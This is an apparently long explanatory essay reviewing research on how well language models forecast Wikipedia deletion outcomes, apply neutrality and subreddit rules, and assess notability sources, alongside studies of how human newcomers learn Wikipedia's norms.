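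The design makes the task easier than choosing from eight outcomes. Guessing would be right half the time, and "no consensus" is not among the options. A mistaken model can also earn partial credit. Suppose the closer deleted an article and the model believes that the result was "keep". It will wrongly reject the statement that the article was deleted. But if the false statement says "merge" or "redirect", the model will correctly reject that one. Only if the false statement happens to say "keep", one time in three, will it get both wrong. For a model that answers consistently and picks the right outcome with probability *a*, the expected score is therefore:

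a + (1 − a) × ⅓

A score of 97.4% corresponds to *a* ≈ 0.96, so the true-or-false format adds only a point or two at this level. The missing outcomes probably matter more. In the eight-outcome test, "no consensus" and the three other low-scoring outcomes made up 11% of discussions.

It is also unclear whether the model could see how each editor had voted. Han and colleagues removed "voting results" and other statements of the outcome from the text, but "voting results" could mean every editor's bold label or only a summary of the result. According to Mayfield, the collection stores each vote separately from the reasons for it, so the researchers could have used the reasons alone or put the votes back in. If the model saw the votes, simple counting could account for most of the score. Otherwise, the result is a considerable advance in reading editors' reasons.

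A further complication is that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's general training data may have included some of the discussions and their outcomes. The discussions date from 2018 or earlier and have been public ever since. Han and colleagues do not report checking for this.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

It would be easy to line up 93.5%, 0.58 and 97.4% and conclude that forecasting got worse and then improved. But each score answers a different question:

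| Test | Discussions | Task | Votes | Simple baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfield and Black | 2005–2018 | Choose keep or delete | Visible | 74.0% accuracy | 93.5% accuracy |
| Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke | 2023–2024 | Choose among eight outcomes | Visible | About 0.09 F1 | 0.58 F1 |
| Han and colleagues | 2018 or earlier | Judge one proposed outcome true or false | Unclear | 50% accuracy | 97.4% accuracy |

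GPT-4o scored 76% on accuracy and 0.40 on F1 for the same set of answers, so the choice of measure alone can make a model look competent or poor. Measuring how much forecasting has improved would require running the old and new models on the same recent discussions, with the same outcomes to choose from and the votes removed.

Models predict outcomes well when a discussion is finished and ended in one of the common ways. They are much less reliable while a discussion is still open or when it ends without consensus. Counting the votes would work nearly as well, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a model has followed the arguments. Ties and cases where the closer overruled the majority would be a better test of that. They make up about an eighth of Mayfield and Black's discussions, but none of these studies reports how its models did on them.

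## Judging content with no discussion to read

When an editor first doubts an article's notability, no one has voted yet, so the editor has only the article, the guidelines and whatever a search turns up. An agent meant to judge as editors do has to work from the same material. The closest tests of this ability cover Wikipedia's policy on neutral writing and the local rules of communities on the discussion site Reddit, rather than notability.

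### Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors should, among other things, avoid stating opinions as facts and prefer nonjudgmental language. Editors have explained the policy in tutorials, examples and lists of common questions, but they still argue about how it applies. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this policy to test whether a written rule is enough to make a language model judge content as a community member would.

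The material came from Wikipedia's edit history between 2004 and 2019. Each passage that an editor had changed for neutrality was paired with its edited version. A model saw one version at a time and had to label it "biased" or "neutral". Half the passages were biased, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The researchers tried three models from early 2024 and gave each of them three definitions of neutrality. One was minimal and contained nothing specific to Wikipedia, one was the policy's own wording, and one added a description of the kinds of biased language in the data. Each definition came with or without ten labelled examples on the same topic. That made 18 combinations, each tested on 300 passages:

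| Model | Minimal definition | Minimal, with examples | Policy text | Policy text, with examples | Policy text and types of bias | Same, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 57% | 56% | 53% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Mistral-Medium | 57% | 61% | 60% | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 61% | 63% | 59% | 61% | 60% |

The best accuracy was 63% (the paper's abstract gives 64%). Giving the models the policy text made almost no difference. Without examples in the prompt, the three models averaged 57.7% with the minimal definition and 58.7% with the policy text, and no model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts. Each score has a margin of error of about five and a half percentage points, so a small benefit could have gone undetected, but probably not a large one. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help, nor did automatic methods for improving the prompt.

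The models also erred in different directions. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, Mistral-Medium tended to answer "neutral", and GPT-4 was balanced. All three had the same instructions, so their different standards of neutrality apparently came from their general training, and the policy text did not replace them.

Much of the models' success came on passages with an obviously subjective term, such as "brilliant", and they did badly on passages without one. Relying on such words also caused false alarms. GPT-4 labelled one passage biased because it contained the word "hypocrite", although the passage only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

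It is hard to tell how far 63% falls below a good editor's score. Each label records one editor's judgment at one time, and the models saw the passage without the rest of the article. In earlier research that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people recruited online identified the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time. Nobody gave the 300 passages to a panel of experienced editors, which would have shown how often they agree with one another.

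The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite 200 of the biased passages under four sets of instructions. On average, it removed 79% of the words that the Wikipedia editor had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched the editor's. It changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' four, and mostly added words, whereas editors mostly cut them. For example, an editor deleted the word "unfortunately" from a sentence about a language of Java, while GPT-4 rephrased much of the sentence. Telling it to make only necessary changes reduced the extra editing but did not eliminate it.

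When 147 people recruited online compared GPT-4's rewrites with editors' rewrites, without knowing who had written them, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. Their preference may sometimes have been justified. For example, an editor had changed the statement that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions to the stronger claim that it "treats" them, while one of GPT-4's versions had "claims to treat". But the judges were more like Wikipedia's readers than its editors. Developers who relied on public ratings could easily conclude that their agent had learned the community's standard when it had learned one the public preferred.

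These scores are out of date, because all three models are several generations old. Later research on neutrality has mostly addressed other questions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares Wikipedia with an AI-written rival, had several newer models rate articles against a definition based on the neutrality policy. When the researchers reworded the instructions, 86% of the ratings on a five-point scale stayed the same. This suggests the ratings are fairly consistent, but a model can consistently apply a different standard from the editors'.

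Models trained on editors' neutrality corrections have generally detected violations well, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025). The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that editors' past decisions contain information about the norm that the policy page lacks.

### Subreddit rules

Studies of Reddit allow a closer look at that possibility. Reddit consists of thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators who remove posts and comments. Ashkinaze and colleagues summarise two early studies. Kolla and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the rules of nine subreddits. It correctly passed 92% of acceptable posts but caught only 43% of those that broke a rule. Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT 3.5 predicted moderators' decisions with 64% accuracy.

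Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, separated the effect of the rules from that of knowing which community was involved. They used comments from 97 subreddits in 2016 and 2017, half of which moderators had removed. They compared ChatGPT with BERT, the older and much smaller language model that Mayfield and Black used for deletion discussions:

| Model | What it had to go on | Average F1 |
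|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The comment | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT | The comment and the subreddit's name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT | The comment, the name and the official rules | 0.68 |
| BERT | Training on past decisions from many subreddits together | 0.73 |
| BERT | Training on past decisions from the subreddit in question | 0.81 |

Giving ChatGPT the name of the subreddit helped it a great deal, but giving it the rules brought no improvement on average. Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons why the rules didn't help. Most violations are things that nearly every community forbids, such as insults and spam, so ChatGPT recognises them anyway. For the rest, the official rule often doesn't show what moderators will remove.

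The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers asked whether moderators *would delete* the comment when the prompt gave only the name, but whether the rules *prohibited* it when the prompt included the rules. The answer key recorded deletions, which favours the first question because it calls for a forecast rather than a judgment. The researchers also collected the rules through Reddit's current interface, probably years after the moderators made their decisions.

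The rules did help in some communities. On a subreddit for fantasy football, a game in which people pick imaginary teams of real players, they raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48. BERT, trained on that subreddit's decisions, scored 0.82. To find out what BERT had learned, Kim and colleagues trained a variant of it that can score short phrases. On the fantasy football subreddit, phrases such as "should I use" predicted removal, which fits a written rule against threads about one's own team. On r/Games, a subreddit about video games, comments that criticised game companies were often removed, and place names such as "Utah" also predicted removal. Kim and colleagues take the place names as evidence that these moderators enforce the common ban on off-topic comments unusually strictly, which the ban's wording doesn't reveal.

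A classifier trained on moderators' decisions can learn to flag a word even when the comment containing it is harmless. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with "mod", short for moderator. They wrote 50 harmless comments containing the word, with the help of chatbots, and 16 of their 60 trained classifiers flagged all of them. The classifiers had learned a real pattern, since moderators often remove complaints about themselves, and about a third of subreddits removed more than 80% of the comments that mentioned a "mod". But moderators might not endorse removing the harmless ones. A model trained on Wikipedia's deletion decisions could similarly learn to treat the word "startup" as a reason to delete an article.

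More recent models still have this problem. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini Flash, on comments from 24 mostly political or controversial subreddits that publish their moderation logs. Each model was given a comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, then asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The models' F1, averaged over the two answers, was between 0.58 and 0.61 when human moderators had agreed about the comment, and between 0.39 and 0.52 when moderators had overruled one another. Flipping a coin would score about 0.5 or slightly less.

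To check whether the disputed comments were harder in themselves, the researchers trained a classifier on the decisions and measured how much the text of each comment helped it:

PVI = log₂ P(decision, given the comment) − log₂ P(decision)

PVI (*pointwise V-information*) is positive if reading a comment raises the classifier's probability for the moderators' final decision, and negative if it lowers it. For example, moderators removed a comment ending "after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". Its PVI was −2.9, which means the comment lowered the classifier's probability of removal from 50% to about 7%. Comments that human moderators had disputed generally scored lower than undisputed ones.

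Alipour and colleagues infer that better models may not be enough. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the classifier and the six models saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, while moderators could see what the "experiment" was. The result does show that the information needed for a decision may lie outside the item being judged. For notability, that information is in the sources.

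Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested whether past decisions add anything to written rules. They studied two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice with a probability instead of writing text. In one test, the models had to name the subreddit rule that a comment broke or answer that it broke none. Along with the rules, they were given the five most similar earlier cases and the moderators' decisions. Jev generally became better at picking the right rule. Laya often just changed how readily it found a violation, without getting better at telling violations from acceptable comments. Precedents can therefore add something to the rules, but only for a model that can tell which similarities matter, as Hart's boy must when he watches his father take off his hat in church.

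*VASTU* (2026) studies community standards in 15 subreddits through members' votes on comments. These votes express approval, not just tolerance. The paper also concludes that language models struggle.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that such difficulties are to be expected. Moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise their understanding of a rule, but a prompt contains only the wording they have arrived at. Neumann and colleagues also warn that a community might start rewriting its rules so that a model applies them properly, which would let the technology shape the norm. Their position paper reports no experiment. The Reddit results support its claim about written rules, but a prompt can also include past decisions, as Mazzoni and Failla's did, and those decisions reflect some of the community's deliberation.

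### Predicting deletion from the page

Research on deletion began with much simpler programs. In 2013, Gelley and Suel, in *Automated Decision Support for Human Tasks in a Collaborative System*, trained classifiers to predict deletion from the page alone. They had to save pages before administrators deleted them, so they checked the list of candidates for speedy deletion every 12 minutes in late 2011 and downloaded each week's AfD nominations in early 2013. They later looked up which pages had survived.

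The program described each page by up to 41 features, in five groups:

- *Author*: how long the author had been registered, how many edits they had made and whether Wikipedia later blocked them.
- *Topic*: the number of search results for the title, page views and links from other pages.
- *Revision history*: how many people had edited the page, and whether its title resembled the author's username, a sign of autobiography.
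- *Article*: the number of references, images, sections and categories.
- *Language*: reading level and the proportions of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

A *random forest* then made the prediction. It combines the votes of many decision trees (40 here), each of which applies a series of tests to the features.

For speedy deletions, 98.6% of the pages the program flagged had been deleted, and it found 97.5% of the deleted pages. The figures were 98% and 71% for proposed deletions, and 96% and 33% for AfD. The AfD set had 270 deleted articles and 798 kept ones, so the program found about 89 of the deleted articles, missed 181 and wrongly flagged about four. Overall it was right about 83% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "keep". It recognised the most obvious cases but was little help with the rest, which need judgment.

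Even the excellent results for speedy deletion depended little on what the articles were about. On a set of new pages, using only information about the author gave 92.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for all the features and 72.7% for always choosing the more common outcome. Gelley (2013), in *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia*, found that people who had joined that day created 76% of the deleted pages and 22% of the kept ones.

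Counting references was of limited use. In Gelley's data, 34% of kept pages and 9% of deleted pages had more than one reference, but most deleted pages were only minutes old. Among pages older than a week, the figures were 19% and 14%. Gelley and Suel acknowledged that a program could not easily tell whether a reference was relevant and reliable, so theirs could only count them.

The retrained Tally, the invented program that rejected a shabby article about a well-documented bridge, has this weakness. Gelley and Suel raised a related worry themselves. Deleted pages had more verbs, perhaps because people promoting something write that way, or perhaps because editors judge by style and don't check the subject. If editors do judge by style, a program trained on their decisions would repeat the mistake, and authors could learn from it to get a page through by changing its style.

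The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, later built a draft-quality model for sorting new pages. It separates spam, vandalism and personal attacks from drafts that are acceptable in those respects. These three categories are grounds for speedy deletion, and an editor can usually identify them by reading the page. The model is not designed to assess notability, so it passes a polite, tidy article about a company that nobody else has written about.

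### ChatGPT's advice on a rejected draft

A language model can at least write about notability. In July 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales tried this with a new editor's draft that had been rejected, revised and rejected again with the same standard message. Wales could not tell exactly what was wrong with the draft, so he gave the page to ChatGPT and asked for advice. He called the reply "pretty good" and suggested that newcomers might receive something similar instead of a form letter.

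404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* reported that other editors found ChatGPT's advice full of mistakes. ChatGPT had recommended relying on press releases from Harvard Business School, although press releases do not count towards notability. Editors also complained that it confused notability with the separate requirements that readers can verify an article's content and that the article gives each point of view its proper weight. One pointed out that even if only 5% of the advice were wrong, newcomers would learn a distorted version of the rules and pass it on.

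ChatGPT also suggested a source that the draft did not include. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* reported this as "non-existent sources", a more serious charge. A good reviewer points the author to sources missing from a draft, provided that the sources exist and meet the guideline.

The press release error broke a written rule, and an instruction that spells out the rule might well prevent it. The trial covered one reply about one draft, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. It is better evidence of who can detect them. Wales, who has been involved with Wikipedia from the beginning, found the advice plausible, but editors who regularly review drafts saw what was wrong with it. The people who preferred GPT-4's neutral rewrites were not regular editors either.

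Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) also complained about the sources language models gave. One said that when a model gave any at all, they tended to be "unreliable junk commercial websites" that exist to attract clicks. An agent that assesses notability must therefore be able to reject most of the sources it finds.

### Assessing the sources for one company

In an invented example, an editor asks an agent whether the company Larkmoor Pumps is notable. Larkmoor has made industrial pumps in the same town since 1961. Its Wikipedia article is four sentences long and cites only the company's website.

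The agent first has to search. It should try the company's former names, leave out the many shops that sell its pumps, and look in books and newspaper archives as well as on the web. Suppose it finds five things:

| Source | Depth | Independence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| History page on the company's website | Passes | Fails | Doubtful |
| National newspaper's list of export awards, with one sentence on Larkmoor | Fails | Passes | Passes |
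| Regional newspaper story of 500 words about a new factory, half of it quoting the chief executive | Doubtful | Doubtful | Passes |
| Trade magazine's 900-word test of a Larkmoor pump | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Three pages on a 1974 strike at the factory, in a book from a university press | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |

The written rules settle the top two rows, and they would also rule out counting any reprints of the factory story in other newspapers.

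The newspaper story needs more judgment because the reporter is independent of Larkmoor but the chief executive is not. An agent could remove everything that comes from the company, including figures the reporter probably copied from a press release, and see what is left. If 150 words remain, no rule states whether that is enough. The agent also has to know whether editors would expect a pump manufacturer to have some coverage from outside the area, as they do for a town councillor.

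The magazine article is long, but it is about a pump, and Wikipedia editors could reasonably differ over how much it tells a reader about the company. Larkmoor also advertises in the magazine. Some trade magazines keep their reviewers away from their advertisers, while others print whatever the advertisers send. Wikipedia editors who work on engineering articles tend to know which magazines do which. This is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, so somebody could write it down for the agent.

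The book is the best source, but its three pages on a strike may be better evidence for an article about the strike, or for a paragraph in the article about the town. An editor would consider which would serve readers best. If the agent has seen only a few lines of the book in an online preview, it should report that it has not read the pages.

The agent then has to weigh the total. Suppose that 90% of experienced editors would accept the book, 60% the newspaper story and 50% the magazine article, and that each editor wants two acceptable sources. If editors' opinions of the three sources were unrelated, the share who found at least two acceptable would be:

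(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.75

The terms cover editors who accept all three sources, only the book and the newspaper, only the book and the magazine, and only the newspaper and the magazine. But editors who are strict about one source tend to be strict about the others. If everyone who accepts a weaker source also accepts the stronger ones, an editor accepts at least two sources only if they accept the newspaper story, and the share who accept at least two drops to 60%. To estimate how divided editors would be, the agent therefore needs to know how their standards vary, as well as assess each source.

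A careful answer would report that the book counts, that the case depends on the newspaper story, and that most editors would probably keep the article. It would also mention that local newspapers from the 1960s and 1970s may exist only on paper. Unlike a bare "notable", this answer would give an editor details to check.

### A test on new nominations

None of the studies above gave a current agent a newly nominated article and let it search for sources. Such a test could use most of their designs, but it would need new nominations, because a model may have seen an old discussion and its outcome during training, or may know about coverage that appeared years after the decision.

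Choosing nominations made after the model's training cut-off keeps the discussions out of the training data, but an agent with a search engine could still find them or news stories about them. The safest method is to run the agent as soon as an editor makes a nomination, before anyone has replied. Researchers would save the article and everything the agent opened, and store its verdict privately so that it could not influence the debate. A week or more later, they would compare the verdict with the result. At about 90 nominations a day, one week would provide about 630 cases. If the agent were right in 80% of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

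The same model should also judge every article under three other conditions, which are without search, without the guidelines, and with the guidelines plus the essays that record common outcomes. Comparing the results would show what each kind of help adds, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did for the neutrality policy. A classifier like Gelley and Suel's should be the baseline, because an agent that can't beat a program that looks only at the author and the formatting hasn't shown that it can assess sources. The sample also needs articles that nobody has nominated for deletion, including poor-quality articles on well-documented subjects, because otherwise an agent could score well just by doubting that subjects are notable.

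For the reasons given earlier, researchers need more than the closer's decision as an answer key. Five experienced editors could each judge the same random subset of perhaps 100 articles, searching for sources and reaching a verdict without reading the discussion. If two editors chosen at random agree on 80% of the articles, an agent that agrees with a typical editor on 78% is judging about as editors do, but one that agrees on only 65% is not. The editors should also mark which sources they accept, so that researchers can tell when an agent reached the right verdict by relying on an unacceptable source, such as a press release. Recruiting the editors would probably be the hardest part. Ashkinaze and colleagues considered a panel of Wikipedia editors the ideal standard for their own study but expected them to be hard to recruit.

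## How human newcomers learn the norms

Most of the experienced editors who would supply the answer key for such a test probably learned what counts as notable by editing rather than by studying the guideline. Researchers call the way new members learn a community's habits and judgments *newcomer socialisation*. They have studied it closely on Wikipedia, mainly because the site was losing new editors, so their experiments tend to measure whether newcomers stay and how much they edit, not whether they get better at judging notability. Someone who leaves after an afternoon has no time to learn, but an editor can stay for years and still judge sources badly.

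### From small fixes to community concerns

The best-known theory of this kind of learning comes from Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, whose book *Situated Learning* (1991) describes how people join a trade or group by doing small, useful, low-risk parts of its real work. They called this *legitimate peripheral participation*. *Becoming Wikipedian* (Bryant, Forte and Bruckman, 2005) summarises one of their examples, a tailor's shop. Apprentices begin with the finishing touches on garments, move on to sewing and only later cut the cloth. Mistakes are hardest to undo in cutting, and by then the apprentices have handled many finished garments. They also practise on children's clothes and underwear before they make the men's trousers the shop specialises in.

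The theory also predicts when learning will fail. Lave and Wenger describe apprentice butchers who worked apart from the skilled meat cutters and so had little chance to see or try the advanced work.

Bryant and colleagues interviewed nine active Wikipedians in the site's early years. All nine had started with subjects they already knew, such as a South American writer, railways or Wales. One would "fix a comma here and there" but hesitated to restructure an article. None of them mentioned other editors when describing these first edits. Unlike a tailor's apprentice, who knows there is a trade to join, they had seen a collection of articles and had not realised there was a community behind it.

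Later, the interviewees began to monitor articles using a *watchlist*, which shows registered editors recent changes to the articles they have put on it. All nine said that checking it was one of the first things they did on logging in, and one was watching 373 pages. Editors use watchlists mainly to catch vandalism and mistakes, but they also see how other people change articles they know well. One interviewee was taught more directly, learning the formatting conventions when "people started sending me messages telling me where I was going wrong". Eventually the interviewees came to care about the encyclopedia as a whole and about how its members treated one another. Discussion pages and page histories had been available to them from the start, but they took no notice of them until they needed them for their work.

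An editor who follows this path has probably seen other people add, question and remove hundreds of sources before voting in a deletion discussion. Editors may get their shared sense of how much coverage is enough from this experience, although Bryant and colleagues did not ask about notability. They also interviewed only people who had stayed, and who were describing their own past, so their sample leaves out anyone who took the same first steps and gave up.

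### First articles and fast rejections

*Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) reports that one in three new editors creates an article immediately after registering. A new article first requires a judgment about notability, and other editors react to it quickly. In Gelley's collection of speedy deletions from late 2011, editors had nominated 47% of the articles within ten minutes of their creation and 90% within a day. Gelley concluded that most of the articles' creators were not vandals and did not know that their subjects fell short of the notability standard.

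Speedy deletion teaches newcomers little about why their article was removed. Geiger and Ford found that administrators used this process for about 60% of all deletions between June 2007 and July 2011, and deleted 497,397 articles for "no indication of importance". Administrators apply that criterion to what the page claims, not what the subject has done, so an author may conclude that the subject can't qualify for an article when the page only failed to explain why the subject mattered.

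Newcomers could learn more from AfD, where editors give reasons that anyone can read, but few take part. In 74% of the discussions that Geiger and Ford counted, every participant had taken part in at least one before, and another 18% had a single first-timer. Since a first-timer at AfD may have edited articles for years, newcomers to Wikipedia must be rarer still. Few authors defend their own articles there.

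Unlike the butchers' apprentices, newcomers can watch deletion discussions. Geiger and Ford suggest that jargon and complicated procedures keep them away, and that many article creators do not know how to add the citations that might save an article. Their explanation is plausible, but they counted who took part and did not ask absent newcomers why they stayed away. Some article creators had probably left Wikipedia before the discussion began.

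When regulars talk to one another, they leave out much of what a beginner would need to hear. A model trained on the archive therefore gets relatively few examples of an expert explaining a beginner's mistake. Even when novices take part, the two sides may not address each other's arguments, as happened in the cricket club discussion.

### Why fewer newcomers stayed

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues investigated whether newcomers had got worse or were being treated worse. They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Coders read each person's first session of edits, without knowing its date, and sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people who were trying but not succeeding,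 and people who made valuable contributions. The researchers called the last two groups "desirable". They counted newcomers as surviving if they edited again between two and six months after the first session.

The share of newcomers who were desirable fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed fairly level. Their treatment changed more. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the proportion of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted (undone by another editor) in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and their survival rate fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The coders had the impression that most of these reverts came from misunderstandings about the community's norms.

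Halfaker and colleagues then estimated how each kind of rejection related to survival among 1,708 desirable newcomers, controlling for the year and the number of edits in the first session. The model's coefficients convert into multipliers for the odds of staying:

- Deletion of the newcomer's work: exp(−0.80) ≈ 0.45
- A revert: exp(−0.50) ≈ 0.61
- The additional effect if the reverting editor used an automated tool: exp(−2.16) ≈ 0.12

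The last figure is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.97, so the tool may have added almost nothing to the effect of rejection. In a sample of 100,000 newcomers of every kind, the extra multiplier was a more precise 0.51, but that sample includes vandals, whom the tools are designed to catch. It is therefore fairly clear that newcomers whose work is rejected tend to leave, but less clear how much worse rejection through a tool is. Even the first finding is a correlation, and within the desirable group, the people whose edits were reverted may have been less committed to begin with.

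The tools also affected whether anyone explained the rejection. By convention, an editor whose change has been undone should raise it on the article's discussion page, and the editor who undid it should reply. Veterans who reverted newcomers by hand replied to 67% of their attempts to discuss the revert in 2005 and 56% in 2010. Those who used Huggle, a program for reviewing and undoing edits quickly, replied to 7%. Newcomers also made 2,250 attempts to discuss a rejection with an automated editor, and none of the major bots could answer. An explanation is most likely to be useful at this point, when newcomers have just made a mistake and are asking what it was.

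Newcomers also had less chance to shape the rules. The community accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies and guidelines in 2005, then 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Newer editors' changes to existing rules were more likely to be reverted than veterans' changes. Halfaker and colleagues call this calcification. It could partly be because most of the necessary rules already existed, or because newer editors suggested worse changes. Meanwhile, editors wrote 69 essays in 2005 and at least 185 in every year after 2006, so much of the newer advice is in essays rather than the rules.

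### Review before publication

In Articles for Creation, volunteers review a newcomer's draft before it enters the encyclopedia. At the time of the 2014 study, reviewers needed more than 500 accepted edits and 90 days' experience. They checked first for serious policy violations, then for notability and verifiability, and finally for neutral, encyclopedic writing. If they declined a draft, they gave a reason, and the author could revise and resubmit it. The process seems to offer most of what an apprentice needs, including a protected place to work and comments from an expert.

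Newcomers never submitted 29.4% of their drafts. First reviews were usually quick, with 65.5% arriving within a day. The larger problem was that drafts attracted fewer other editors than articles that newcomers published directly, partly because Google did not index drafts and articles did not link to them. When an article is live, another editor may add a missing source, and the newcomer can see how it is done. A newcomer whose draft is declined is told what is wrong but usually has to fix it alone.

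Reviewers can also give a mistaken reason for declining a draft. One reviewer declined a draft that cited medical journals, giving inadequate references as the reason. The author asked for help on the medical editors' discussion page, and another reviewer accepted the draft within an hour, with the references unchanged. Reviewers twice declined an article about an Emmy-winning television programme from the 1980s, and it was published 15 months after its author started it. Reviewers know Wikipedia's general policies but may not know the rule for a particular field. They often judge only what the draft contains, because searching for sources takes time. They also face complaints when they accept a weak draft, so declining is safer for them.

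An author in this position may learn a stricter norm than the community holds, and so might a program. Schneider and colleagues proposed training a model on these reviews to pick out promising drafts, since each review includes a reason. Unless somebody checked the reviews first, the model would learn the reviewers' caution along with their knowledge.

The researchers also link the process to a fall in the number of lasting articles per new author, but the timing fits only loosely. The fall came in February 2011, before newcomers' use of drafts rose sharply in the middle of that year.

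### Attempts to teach newcomers

*Socialization Tactics in Wikipedia and Their Effects* (Choi, Alexander and colleagues, 2010) examined 422 messages from experienced editors to 301 new members of 12 WikiProjects, groups of editors who work on a common topic (in this case a US state). The researchers looked for the methods that employers use with new employees and found almost none. No project had a curriculum, formal mentors or a graded series of tasks. Editors taught newcomers through individual messages, which the researchers sorted into invitations, welcomes, requests for work, offers of help, praise, constructive criticism and personal remarks.

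Standard template messages were associated with 12.9% fewer later edits, and personally written ones with 7.4% more. Of the seven kinds of message, only constructive criticism had a significant overall association with later work (10.7% more edits). In one example, a project member noticed that a newcomer was drawing heavily on a university's special collections for the articles they were writing. The member warned that copied wording could get those articles deleted, and explained how to combine several sources and rephrase them.

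Experienced editors may save their careful criticism for newcomers who already look promising, so the criticism itself may not have made people edit more. The statistical control for earlier edits only partly corrects for this.

Editors can't write a personal message to every newcomer, so researchers have also tried to improve the standard messages. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic* (2012) describes an experiment that varied the pre-written warnings sent to newcomers after a rejection. Which version worked best depended on why the newcomer had joined.

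The Teahouse is a friendly forum on the English Wikipedia where newcomers can ask experienced editors questions. In a controlled experiment, Morgan and Halfaker (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, compared newcomers who were invited to it with others who were not. The invited group stayed at a higher rate in both the short and long term, whether they had edited a little or a lot. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that contact with helpful people keeps newcomers on the site.

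The Wikipedia Adventure was a tutorial game whose missions taught newcomers to cite sources, write neutrally and communicate with other editors. Its players liked it. Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* describes an experiment that invited 1,751 accounts to play, chosen at random from 1,967 new accounts that seemed to be editing in good faith. Only 386 played any of it. Over about six months, neither the invitation nor the game had a significant effect on how much people edited, how much they used discussion pages or how well their contributions lasted.

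That null result from *The Wikipedia Adventure* (2017) does not rule out a modest benefit. About 22% of the invited group played, so if playing had raised a person's edits by 20%, the average for the whole group would have risen by only 0.22 × 20% ≈ 4.4%. With 216 uninvited people for comparison, a difference that small would be easy to miss. The researchers suggest that a friendly game may not make up for harsh treatment afterwards, and that enjoying a game is different from enjoying editing. Another possible reason is that a tutorial covers questions before learners have run into them, while people come to the Teahouse with a problem they already have. However, the two experiments do not establish that the Teahouse works better, since one may have been more able to detect an effect.

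The Wikipedia Education Program is the closest thing Wikipedia has to an apprenticeship. Students learn the norms, make simple corrections and then take on harder work. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found these students made better contributions than similar newcomers and were more likely to stay. The order of the tasks may not fully explain these results, because students also have a course to complete.

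Warncke-Wang and colleagues at the Wikimedia Foundation tried to offer something similar to everyone. They explicitly based their Newcomer Homepage on Lave and Wenger's theory. It suggests articles on topics the newcomer has chosen, with tasks marked as easy (copyediting or adding links), medium (adding references) or hard (expanding short articles). It also assigns each newcomer a mentor to answer questions. A controlled experiment on 27 non-English Wikipedias found "modest gains", which varied between groups of newcomers. The experiment tested the homepage as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the mentors contributed. An earlier mentoring programme had mixed success.

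Even the hard tasks described in the research start from an existing article, so newcomers can work through all three levels without having to decide whether a subject deserves one.

### Newcomers who use language models

Language models let newcomers attempt the hardest work right away. For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen interviewed 16 editors who had used these models in their editing. One newcomer, who had to pay for transport to reach a library, asked an AI about a topic before making the trip. He also asked how to start an article and learned that it would need citations and a notable subject.

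When a model produces finished text, the newcomer has to decide whether it is fit to publish. One newcomer read ChatGPT's output several times but couldn't tell what to remove until an experienced editor pointed it out. An editor with 20 years' experience said that he quickly knows what is allowed, whereas a new user would just "accept, accept, accept". Editors tended to spot and reject newcomers' AI-assisted work but generally accepted that of experienced editors, one of whom was praised for copyediting that ChatGPT had done.

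The researchers conclude that language models interrupt legitimate peripheral participation, because newcomers must act as editorial judges before they have practised on smaller tasks. The interviews illustrate this well but cannot show how common it is. Everyone interviewed had chosen to use a language model. Only four had been editing for less than two years, and one of those had already made more than 5,000 edits, so much of the study's evidence about newcomers comes from experienced editors.

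Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that newcomers might have gone straight to writing articles anyway. The earlier finding that one in three did so, long before ChatGPT, supports this. Their first attempts probably look different now. Reviewers used to be able to recognize a beginner who needed help by the clumsy formatting and chatty tone, but a fluent draft can hide the same misunderstanding of notability.

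### What an agent could receive

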